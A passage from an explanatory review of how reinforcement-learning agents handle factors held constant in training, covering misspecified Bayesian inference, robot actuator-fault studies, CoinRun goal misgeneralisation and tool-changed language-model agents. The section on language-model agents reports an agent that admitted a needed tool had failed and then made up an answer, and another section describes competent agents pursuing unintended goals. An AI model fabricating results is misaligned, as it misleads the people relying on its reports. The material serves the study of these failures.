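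Even the empty-arm test doesn't correct the encoder. If the encoder's input shows that the block is out of reach, all three mass hypotheses predict 6 m/s². A reading of 3 m/s² is then extremely but equally improbable under each, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. The 18 nats favour half strength over full strength, but the encoder never compares those two. If the input doesn't show whether the arm is empty, the result is worse, because a 1 kg block would produce exactly 3 m/s². The improbable reading is useful only if another part of the system compares it with the prediction, as detectors that monitor transitions do.

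Mistaking a fault for a familiar condition may be harmless if the robot still acts correctly. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) make a version of this argument for a walking robot in *RMA*, the paper that introduced rapid motor adaptation. Their system compresses 17 numbers that describe the environment into 8, then estimates those 8 from the last half-second of movement. They acknowledge that some properties may vary together "with identical effects on observables", and argue that the estimate doesn't have to be true as long as it leads to the right action. Motor strength was among the properties varied in training, but only between 90 and 110 per cent of normal.

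The argument holds while the arm keeps pushing the block, because the command that suits a healthy motor and a 2 kg block also suits a half-strength motor and a 0.5 kg block. It fails once the robot puts the block down and its arm moves at half the expected acceleration. Song and Boularias describe a similar limit: confusing mass with friction matters little in the middle of the table, but it matters at the edge, where the robot has to predict whether the object will fall. A failing motor may also be a reason to stop instead of pushing harder, which the argument doesn't account for.

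An encoder can distinguish a fault from a familiar condition if its training includes labeled faults. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the health of each joint from the last ten steps of observations and actions. They weakened joints at random in the simulator, so joint health varied during training, and gave the network the true values as targets.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

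A fault seldom matches a familiar condition exactly. Suppose the half-strength motor pushes a 2 kg block, so the acceleration is 1 m/s². None of the three training masses would produce this acceleration. The 4 kg hypothesis is the closest, at 1.2 m/s², so the encoder's probability still converges on it.

Statisticians have a general result for this situation. Let p₀ be the true distribution of the readings y and p_θ the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly θ fits:

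D(θ) = E[ log p₀(y) − log p_θ(y) ]

The average is over readings from the true distribution. After n independent readings, the log-odds of hypothesis θ over a rival θ' have grown by about n × (D(θ') − D(θ)). The log-odds of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence therefore keep growing against every rival, even if every hypothesis on the list is false. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite list, the probability of the closest hypothesis tends to 1 if it is strictly closest, every divergence is finite and every hypothesis starts with nonzero probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version for much larger sets of hypotheses, under conditions on the complexity of the set and on how much initial probability lies near the closest member. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration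 in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the initial probabilities is not enough by itself.

For the arm, the divergence is the squared gap between the true and predicted accelerations, divided by 2σ². It is 0.08 nats for the 4 kg hypothesis, 2 for 2 kg and 8 for 1 kg. Each reading adds about 1.92 nats in favour of 4 kg over 2 kg, so after ten readings the odds exceed 200 million to one. Over those ten readings, the evidence that 4 kg is itself wrong reaches only 0.8 nats, so the encoder's confidence in this wrong answer grows 24 times as fast as the evidence against it.

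High confidence in an estimate is poor evidence that the transfer is in-task. The encoder's probabilities only compare the hypotheses with one another, so one can be much more probable than the rest even when all of them fit poorly.

### An engine failure read as a crosswind

Sontakke and colleagues illustrate the danger with an aircraft. An agent learns to land in crosswinds of many speeds and directions, always with working engines. After training, one engine fails. The agent has learned of no cause for such disturbances except wind, so it attributes the effects of the failure to a strong crosswind and sends more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead swing the nose from side to side, notice how weakly the aircraft responds, and conclude that an engine has a problem.

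The example is a thought experiment, and the tests in the paper use simulated robots. The ambiguity it shows differs from the one between mass and motor strength. A steady wind adds the same force whatever the pilot does, while a failed engine changes how the aircraft responds to a command, so varying the command can tell them apart. On the empty arm, a steady opposing force of 3 N has the same effect as a half-strength motor when the command is 6 N, since both give 3 m/s². At 12 N, the arm accelerates at 9 m/s² against the opposing force and at 6 m/s² with the weak motor.

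Sontakke and colleagues describe the same confusion for lifting. If the agent fails to lift a block, its encoder rates the training environments with heavy blocks as most similar, whether the block is heavy or a broken actuator makes a light one seem heavy.

### How the policy limits the evidence

The results on wrong hypotheses usually assume that the learner's choices don't affect the data it receives, but a robot's actions do. Sontakke and colleagues note that an agent can miss a change if its policy never leads it to the part of the environment that changed.

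The policy also affects which wrong answer the agent reaches. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, find that when economic agents' hypotheses omit the truth, the agents' final beliefs can depend on their own actions, even if they never stop experimenting. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory to decisions that affect later states. In this setting, the closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest average divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent's strategy leads to each state and action.

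Friction makes this visible in the arm example. Suppose the table has a known friction coefficient of 0.1, the motor is at half strength and the block weighs 0.5 kg. An agent that assumes a healthy motor, and can consider any mass, will estimate the mass at about 1.4 kg if it always pushes with 3 N, 1.6 kg if it always pushes with 6 N and 1.8 kg if it always pushes with 12 N. Each estimate perfectly fits the data from pushes of that force. The agent must vary its pushes to find that no single mass fits all the data.

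### Predictive headroom

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much evidence about a hidden factor is left for an encoder to add. They define predictive headroom as the improvement in predicting the next state that comes from knowing the context c, for an ideal predictor that already knows the current state s and action a:

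headroom = E[ D_KL( T(s' | s, a, c) ‖ T̄(s' | s, a) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and T is the transition function for the true context. T̄ is the average transition function over all contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs at that state and action. The outer average is over the contexts, states and actions in the data, so the headroom can change with the policy even in the same environments.

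The introductory example is a grid world with a hidden wind that pushes the agent towards one wall. When the agent moves along that wall, the wall blocks the drift, so the next state is the same with or without wind. In the open interior the wind does move the agent, but the agent's position is already evidence of the wind, because an agent in a strong wind tends to end up downwind. Knowing the wind therefore doesn't improve the next prediction much in either place.

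They tested both effects on a small grid over 5,000 episodes, with a new wind in each episode and an agent that chose its actions at random. When they weighted every interior position and action equally, transitions under different winds differed by an average of 0.871 nats. Weighting positions and actions by how often they occurred reduced the difference to 0.620 nats. Both figures count every wind equally at every position. When they also accounted for which winds tended to bring the agent to each position, the difference fell to 0.077 nats, which is the headroom.

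The fall from 0.871 to 0.620 reflects where the agent goes. The larger fall, from 0.620 to 0.077, occurs mostly because the state already reveals much of the wind. To check this, Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps without changing the wind. Headroom rose to 0.411 nats, from 0.078 in a separate set of runs, and resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723. In another environment, a hidden corner attracts a moving object. Resetting only the object's position raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, but resetting both position and velocity raised it to 0.473, since the velocity had also stored evidence about the corner. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they don't fully isolate the effect of stored evidence.

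A third environment is closer to an actuator fault. Each action fails with a probability between 0 and 0.9 that stays fixed for the episode. The three figures are 0.062, 0.059 and 0.055 nats, so headroom is low even before accounting for the agent's route. Knowing the failure rate only slightly improves the prediction of any single step.

These numbers do not apply directly to factors held constant in training. Smirnov and colleagues varied the wind across episodes, and their ideal predictor uses the resulting link between position and wind. An agent trained only in still air has no data on that link, so it would not infer wind from a drift towards one wall. Smirnov and colleagues also used random actions, and they caution that a trained policy visits different states, so its headroom has to be estimated from its own data.

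The definition makes precise the earlier point that training does not reward an encoder for representing actuator health. If a factor has the same value in every training environment, knowing that value does not improve predictions, so the factor's headroom is zero, even if a fault would have a large effect after training.

For the arm, suppose that the healthy motor with the 2 kg block and the weak motor with the 0.5 kg block are equally likely. Pushing the block has a headroom of zero. Moving the empty arm has a headroom of almost 0.69 nats, the most any reading can provide when there are two equally likely cases. If the policy moves the empty arm on one step in twenty, the average is about 0.035 nats per step, and a policy that never puts the block down averages zero. A designer can raise the average by choosing actions for the information they provide, which is the purpose of automatic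 experiments.

### How feedback hides a fault

So far, the arm has received fixed commands, but most robots use feedback. The controller compares the actual motion with the intended motion and adjusts the command to reduce the difference. This correction makes a robot reliable, but it can remove the visible signs of a fault. In *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) warn that a faulty system under feedback control may produce normal input and output data, so a method that only monitors these data can miss the fault.

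Suppose the controller aims to accelerate a 1 kg block at 2 m/s² on the frictionless table. A healthy motor needs a command of 2 N. If the motor drops to half strength, the controller raises the command to 4 N to restore that acceleration. Once it has adjusted, a person watching the block notices nothing. The command still shows the fault, but a healthy motor would also need 4 N to accelerate a 2 kg block at that rate. An encoder that receives both the motion and the command will therefore estimate 2 kg, which is inside its training range of 1 to 4 kg.

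A learned policy can have the same effect, because it also chooses each action based on what it observes. If it learned in training to push harder whenever a block moves too slowly, it will also push harder when a weak motor slows the block.

Some control systems are designed to hide faults. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) describes a drone controller that continuously estimates actuator and sensor faults and corrects the commands and measurements for them. As the estimates converge on the true faults, the effects of the faults disappear from the controlled system. *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) places a component between the controller and the machine. Once the system has diagnosed the fault correctly, this component translates signals in both directions so that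 the controller can work as if the machine were healthy, which is called "fault hiding". Both designs estimate or diagnose the fault explicitly, so an operator can obtain a record of it, whereas ordinary feedback compensates without producing one.

Compensation also has a limit, because the motor's force is limited. Suppose the controller can command at most 10 N. The half-strength motor handles the 1 kg block at 8 N, but a 2 kg block would need 12 N. The command stops at 10 N, and the block accelerates at 1.67 m/s² instead of 2. The fault was present all along, but it first affects the motion when the robot takes on this heavier load. Even then, the command and acceleration would be the same with a healthy motor and a 5 kg block.

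## What agents do when a held-constant factor changes

A robot that mistakes a weak motor for a heavy load may still finish its task, or it may fall over. Researchers have trained agents with some factor held constant and then changed it. Robots mostly lost skill when researchers weakened their motors or locked their joints. In a video game where researchers moved the goal but left the physics alone, the agents kept their skill but went to the wrong place.

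### A walking robot with weak motors

*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. The robot has to walk over flat ground at a commanded velocity. At every step the policy receives 48 numbers: the body's velocity and tilt, the command, and the position, speed and previous action of each joint. It outputs a position adjustment for each of the twelve joints. None of these numbers gives a motor's condition, and the previous action is the policy's only direct record of the past.

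In this study, a fault lowers a motor's maximum torque to a fraction ρ of its normal limit, whereas the weak motor on the sliding arm delivered only a fraction of every command. A Go1 motor with ρ = 0.5 works normally until a movement needs more than half its normal maximum torque, so a mild fault may have no effect during a gentle step.

You and colleagues trained each policy in one of two regimes. In the healthy regime, every motor had ρ = 1 throughout, and the domain randomisation used in training did not vary the torque limits. In the degraded regime, one pair of motors was at risk in each episode. Both motors in the pair were healthy in 30 per cent of episodes, weak (ρ between 0.05 and 0.20) in 50 per cent, and dead in 20 per cent.

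The twelve motors form 66 possible pairs. You et al. degraded 44 of them in training and kept the other 22 for testing. The degraded test combined these 22 pairs with nine strengths for each motor, from zero to half of normal. These faults were severe, with affected motors averaging 15 per cent of normal strength.

Each policy trained for 400 million steps, and You and colleagues repeated every training run with three random seeds, then tested all the policies in both regimes. The table gives the results for the centralised network, an ordinary neural network that takes in all 48 numbers and controls all twelve joints. Survival is the share of episodes in which the robot stays on its feet, and velocity error is the root-mean-square difference between the commanded and actual velocity.

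| Motors in training | Motors in testing | Return | Survival | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 33.88 | 1.00 | 0.052 |
| Healthy | Degraded | 16.89 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| Degraded | Degraded | 19.98 | 0.88 | 0.324 |
| Degraded | Healthy | 24.85 | 1.00 | 0.306 |

The second row is the out-of-task case, in which a network trained with healthy motors was tested with motor faults. Its return halved, its velocity error quadrupled, and the robot fell in about three out of ten episodes.

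Compared with healthy training, degraded training raised survival under faults from 0.69 to 0.88, but it also raised the velocity error under faults from 0.205 to 0.324. The network with healthy training seems to keep tracking the commanded velocity and to fall when the legs cannot support it, while the other tracks the command less accurately but stays upright more often. Some of the difference in error could also come from the measurement. If the error covers only the time before a fall, the episodes that went worst contribute the fewest steps.

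The study mainly compared five network designs of similar size. After training on a healthy body, their survival under faults ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, so no design avoided the problem. A graph network, which passes information between neighbouring joints, had the highest survival. But it followed commands poorly even on a healthy body, with a velocity error of 0.302, so its slightly better survival isn't evidence of a more capable policy.

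The design proposed by You and colleagues treats each leg, and the ring of four hips, as a unit. After degraded training, it performed best of the five under faults, with a return of 22.40 and survival of 0.94. After healthy training, its survival under faults was only 0.60, below that of the centralised network. Knowledge of the robot's structure helped the policy learn to compensate for faults, but it was not a substitute for training with faults.

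The last row of the table shows how training on a degraded body affected performance on a healthy one. The centralised network never fell, but its velocity error was 0.306, nearly six times that of the centralised network trained on a healthy body. The design by You et al. did better, at 0.220, which they take as evidence of a broadly effective way of walking. That error is still about four times the 0.056 the design achieved after healthy training, and it varied a good deal between training runs.

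This loss may occur because the policy has too little information to tell which body it has, and so walks cautiously on all of them. The centralised network's error was almost the same with healthy and with degraded motors, which fits this explanation, but You et al. do not analyse the gaits, so it remains a guess. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the loss, because the healthy body had appeared in 30 per cent of the degraded training episodes.

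Testing with weakened motors after training with weakened motors is probably in-task. If every motor was weak in at least one of the 44 training pairs, each motor's strength varied in training and only the pairings were new. Performance was still far below the healthy level. Some of this gap must be physical, since no policy can walk as well with two nearly dead motors, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

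### An arm with a locked joint

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a robot arm with one joint damaged at a time. These large neural networks take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements of the robot's hand, which a lower-level controller converts into joint movements.

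These models learned largely from demonstrations (recordings of a robot doing a task correctly) rather than by trial and error, so the study doesn't directly test reinforcement learning. The distinction between varied and held-constant factors still applies, because demonstrations from working arms contain no more evidence about a locked joint than training episodes with working motors do.

Jo and colleagues ran their main tests on a simulated Franka Panda arm with seven joints, using 40 household-style tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They ran 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 episodes for each fault. With all joints working, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.8 per cent of episodes and π0.5 in 96.6 per cent. When one joint stayed locked for the whole episode, the rates fell to 42.3 and 48.4 per cent, averaged over the seven joints.

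The averages combine very different success rates for individual joints. π0.5 succeeded in 86.9 per cent of episodes with joint 5 locked, but in none with joint 1 locked. The table gives its success rates for each joint, in per cent. The columns for corrected actions and friction report tests described below.

| Joint | Locked | Locked, correction told which joint | Locked, with J-PARC | Friction ×150 | Friction ×300 |
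|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 54.7 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64.3 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 56.1 | 46.6 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Mean | 48.4 | 46.8 | 55.2 | 61.4 | 55.1 |

Jo and colleagues attribute the differences to how much of each joint's range the healthy arm uses during the tasks and how far the hand moves when the joint turns. They multiply the two to measure the joint's importance. Joint 1 produces most of the vertical motion, so locking it makes many tasks physically impossible. Joint 0 mainly moves the hand sideways, and joints 4 and 6 help it grasp and turn objects.

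Restricting a joint to a small range of motion harms performance nearly as much as locking it. When Jo and colleagues confined one joint to 5 per cent of its normal range, centred on its current position, π0.5 averaged 61.3 per cent. At 3 per cent, it averaged 56.6 per cent.

### Impossible tasks and avoidable failures

A damaged arm can fail because the damage has made the task impossible, or because the policy responds badly to damage it could have worked around. Only the second kind of failure is evidence about the policy. To separate the two, Jo and colleagues increased the friction in one joint to 150, 200 or 300 times its normal value. This changes only how the joint responds to commands, so the arm can still reach every position. The average success rate of π0.5 still fell, to 61.4, 57.7 and 55.1 per cent respectively. They conclude that impossible tasks cannot account for all the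 failures.

The per-joint results make this test less clear than the averages suggest. For joints 3, 4, 5 and 6, the rates at 300 times normal friction are within about two percentage points of the rates for a locked joint. The arm's motors kept their normal force limits, so these joints may hardly have moved, which would make the added friction little different from a lock.

Joint 1 gives better evidence. The arm never succeeded with joint 1 locked, so it must have moved that joint whenever it succeeded with high friction. At 150 times normal friction, the arm succeeded in 64.3 per cent of episodes. The joint was still usable, but the success rate was about 32 percentage points lower than with a healthy arm.

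A fault can also reduce a policy's success after the fault ends. Jo and colleagues locked a joint for varying numbers of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with a fully working arm. The longer the lock had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task. After the release, every held-constant factor was back at its training value, but the arm was in a position the policy would not normally have reached. Objects the arm had knocked or pushed aside may have added to the difficulty.

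This is a problem for any plan to detect a fault and return control to the original policy after a repair, because the policy may need a fresh start as well as a working arm.

Not knowing which joint has failed does not seem to be the policy's only problem. Jo and colleagues gave the identity of the faulty joint to a correction method called constrained inverse kinematics. At each step, the method searches for positions of the working joints that bring the hand as close as possible to the policy's target position. With this correction, the average success rate fell slightly, from 48.4 to 46.8 per cent for π0.5 and from 42.3 to 39.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT.

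Jo and colleagues attribute this to the method treating each step separately. Small errors remain after every correction and add up, and the method may also twist the arm into positions that the policy does not handle well. The robot therefore needed a suitable response as well as a correct diagnosis to restore performance.

Training with noisy commands did not help either. RobustVLA, an earlier method that prepares such models for disturbed commands, images and instructions, averaged 47.5 per cent with a locked joint, slightly below the ordinary π0.5. Random noise pushes the hand a different way at every step, while a locked joint distorts its movement consistently throughout the episode. Jo and colleagues found that the two disturbances led the arm through clearly different states.

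Their own remedy is J-PARC, a small network that adjusts the commands of a model whose weights stay fixed. One part uses the last six joint movements to estimate whether a joint is faulty and, if so, which one. Another part uses this estimate, the recent history and the planned actions to alter the direction and distance of the hand's movement, but not the hand's rotation or the gripper.

To train the second part, Jo and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting state, once with a healthy arm and once with a locked joint. When the damaged arm's hand was more than 2 centimetres from the healthy hand's path, the training target was a movement back towards that path. Otherwise the target was no change. They used faults in joints 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and left out joints 1 and 3, whose faults made most tasks nearly impossible.

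J-PARC raised the average success rate with a locked joint from 48.4 to 55.2 per cent for π0.5 and from 42.3 to 46.8 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. It barely changed the results with a healthy arm. The gains for π0.5 were largest with joint 2 locked (37.5 to 56.1 per cent) and with joint 0 locked (57.4 to 72.2 per cent). Because the same joint stayed locked, the arm was already physically capable of these extra successes without J-PARC. They are the study's clearest evidence that some of the original failures were avoidable.

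J-PARC also helped with stiff joints, which it was not trained on. At 300 times normal friction, it raised π0.5's average from 55.1 to 59.2 per cent. But it closed only about a seventh of the gap between an arm with a locked joint and a healthy one. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap any method could close.

On the five joints used in training, nearly half of J-PARC's gain came from learning to steer the hand back towards a normal path, which did not require recognising the fault. π0.5 averaged 66.7 per cent on its own, 71.1 per cent with a version of J-PARC that had neither the fault estimate nor the history, and 76.2 per cent with the full J-PARC.

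Jo and colleagues also tested a real arm, a Trossen WidowX AI, on picking up a bowl and putting it down. With joint 4 or 5 locked, π0.5 failed in every trial without J-PARC and succeeded in most with it. Locking joints with the same numbers on the simulated Panda arm had been the mildest of the seven faults. The two arms have different shapes and their joint numbers don't correspond, so success rates on one arm are a poor guide to success rates on another.

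### A coin in a new place

In both robot studies, the change affected how the agent's commands worked, but in other experiments only the location of the reward changes. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else.

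The training levels differed in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At test time, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

If the designer counts the coin's position as part of the context, it is a held-constant factor and this is an out-of-task transfer. The transition rules and the reward did not change, so running, jumping and touching the coin had the same results as in training. A system that predicted each next state from the current state and action could therefore remain accurate throughout.

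Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" led to the same behaviour and earned the same points, so the training data contained no evidence of which one the designers wanted. The effect of motor strength on a cube's height was undetermined for the same reason.

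An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it by accident, so success rates in this test can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved right, jumping or ducking as it went, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall until time ran out, with the coin in plain view behind it.

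Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Their agent missed somewhat less often than this, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, also tested a proprietary method meant to solve the problem. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go right". When a person chose between them, further training raised the coin collection rate to 71.70 per cent. An agent that pursued the average of both goals reached 65.42 per cent. Because the method is secret, other researchers cannot easily check why it works.

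"Reach the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. It might have learned to head for the wall, or simply to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" better.

The agent's training method uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they trained together on the same levels.

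### Losing skill and pursuing the wrong goal

A robot that falls over and a game character that runs past its coin both score badly, but Langosco and colleagues describe the first kind of failure as one of capability and argue that the second is potentially more dangerous. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that its designers never wanted. For example, a cube robot that always delivered to the same shelf in training might still carry each cube skilfully to that shelf after the staff have moved the goal elsewhere.

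They also give a mathematical test for telling the two apart, using an earlier idea that compares "agents" with "devices". Let τ be the path that a policy takes. The test asks how probable this path is under two kinds of explanation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d

An agent tries to reach some goal R, while a device d follows a fixed rule that links what is directly in front of it to an action. The weights η(R) and η(d) are the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its path is, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device.

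Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square counted as a possible goal. One set of paths led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Paths in another set wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, and for these the probability was 0.07. The paths came from a program written to imitate each kind of failure, so the result shows that the definition works as intended but doesn't show that trained networks divide so neatly. Langosco and colleagues also warn that the calculations become impractical in large environments, where even listing the possible goals is hard.

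The Go1 results are mixed. The robot trained with healthy motors fell more often when its motors were weak, which is a loss of capability. While it stayed up, however, it kept closer to the commanded velocity than the more cautious robot did. It was still pursuing the right goal, but its weak motors could no longer support the attempt.

### How much variation the training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels made the agent go after the moved coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication in which the training coins appeared anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Since the coin's position varied in training, the transfer was in-task, although most of the test positions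 lay outside the training range.

Varying a factor slightly in training does not always stop an agent from relying on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner in training, the agent went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and made the region larger in steps. Performance improved in mazes where the cheese was placed at random, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

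Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why a small share of varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in a share α of the training levels, and returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best achievable. In practice, training stops once the policy's average return is within some small ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that ignores the cheese.

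After deployment, the same agent may meet moved cheese in a much larger share of levels, β. If ignoring the cheese causes a loss greater than C in each of them, the average loss exceeds βC. A habit that caused almost no loss in training can therefore cause a large one. The argument proves only that training can produce such an agent. Whether it does depends on which of the two goals the network learns more easily.

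Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from zero to 10 per cent in three maze games, and also trained some agents entirely on the changed levels. With ordinary domain randomisation, agents in two of the games learned the intended goal only when about 10 per cent of levels broke the usual pattern. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and agents could learn to follow the dish instead, 1 per cent was enough, so the 2 per cent found in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

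Choosing the training levels by regret gave better results. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the current policy gets. An agent that ignores the cheese when it has moved has high regret in those levels, so a program that searches for high regret will select them more often. In the corner game, every such method succeeded with α at 1 per cent. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary randomisation because it could not estimate the best possible return accurately.

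These methods can repeat and multiply rare levels, but if α is zero, there are no rare levels to repeat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that one method could still succeed in that case if its level editor could move the cheese, so some part of training still had to vary the factor.

### What agents choose when the goal is ambiguous

Langosco and colleagues tested which goal an agent follows when its training fits more than one. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape.

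*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most recent study of this kind and is larger than the earlier ones. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes that contained a single object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Each agent was then tested in mazes that contained two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

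Nothing in the training told an agent how to choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

When fitted to three quarters of the pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the rest. The agents' preferences were thus mostly consistent, even in situations that training had not covered.

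Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem. Both studies trained networks on images of mazes, so the type of task alone does not determine which feature an agent will follow.

Agents that were then trained on a second object still valued features of the first, even if the two objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned less about the new object's other feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value redness more and the ring shape less than if the cross had not been red.

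Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It represents the agent by ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences. They trained each agent only once, and all the agents used the same type of network and learning method.

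### Language-model agents with changed tools

Software agents also have factors that are held constant in training. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions about places in Beijing. The model had the same twelve tools throughout training, including one that looked up a place's coordinates from its name and another that found the name belonging to a telephone number. At test time, the model's instructions always described the current tools, including any changes.

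Renaming a tool made little difference. The agent answered 91.4 per cent of questions correctly with the original tools, and between 87.7 and 91.7 per cent when one tool had a new name with the same meaning. It also did fairly well when a tool's description gave a new discount for tickets. Its accuracy dropped steeply when Lv and colleagues swapped the tools' inputs and outputs, so that a tool that had turned telephone numbers into names now turned names into telephone numbers. The agent often acted as if the tools still worked the old way, although the instructions described the change.

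Lv and colleagues also created tasks that the agent could not complete, because a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The agent should have reported that it could not complete the task, but it typically acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Every training task had been solvable, and most of the reward depended on giving the correct answer, so the agent had never gained anything by stopping.

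## Whether training can prepare an agent for a factor that never varied

The Go1 robot and the CoinRun agent both trained on data that left open how they should respond to a later change. A general argument suggests that more training of the same kind would not have helped:

1. Data from a single value of a factor do not show what happens at its other values.
2. A good response to a new value depends on what happens at that value.
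3. Training alone therefore cannot secure a good response.

"Training alone" means learning from data and rewards, with no assumptions about the values that never occurred. The conclusion doesn't rule out an agent handling those values by luck. For example, the Go1 robot trained with healthy motors usually stayed upright with weak ones, although nothing in its training guaranteed this.

### Two worlds with the same training data

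Suppose a robot has trained only with a full battery, and the battery later runs low. In world A, a low battery halves the motors' force, and the robot should push harder. In world B, a low battery also makes the motors overheat under a hard push, and the robot should stop. The two worlds are identical while the battery is full, so they produce the same training data, and any training method produces the same policy in both.

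Let p be the probability that this policy pushes harder when the battery first runs low, and let g be the advantage of the right choice over the wrong one. The policy's expected loss is (1 − p)g in world A and pg in world B. These add up to g, so its expected loss is at least g/2 in one of the worlds. More training doesn't reduce this bound, because the additional data also come from full batteries.

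The robot could find out which conditions it is in by pushing gently and measuring the motor's temperature. But training never rewarded it for doing this or required it to remember the result. Its reaction to unfamiliar readings depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

The first premise therefore holds unless someone adds outside knowledge. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) accept it in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, where they say that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information. Their method supplies some of that information.

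### When one response suits every value

The second premise fails if the same action works whatever value the factor takes. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) work out when an agent has to tell two environments apart. Their agent receives no label for its environment and must rely on its memory of the episode. They call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. An agent doesn't need to know which of two control-equivalent environments it is in, even if their physics differ completely.

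Memory becomes necessary when the environments share a state that every good policy is likely to reach, and no action is good there in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that the contents of memory at that state must then differ by at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε_opt / (ρ γᵗ ε_gap)

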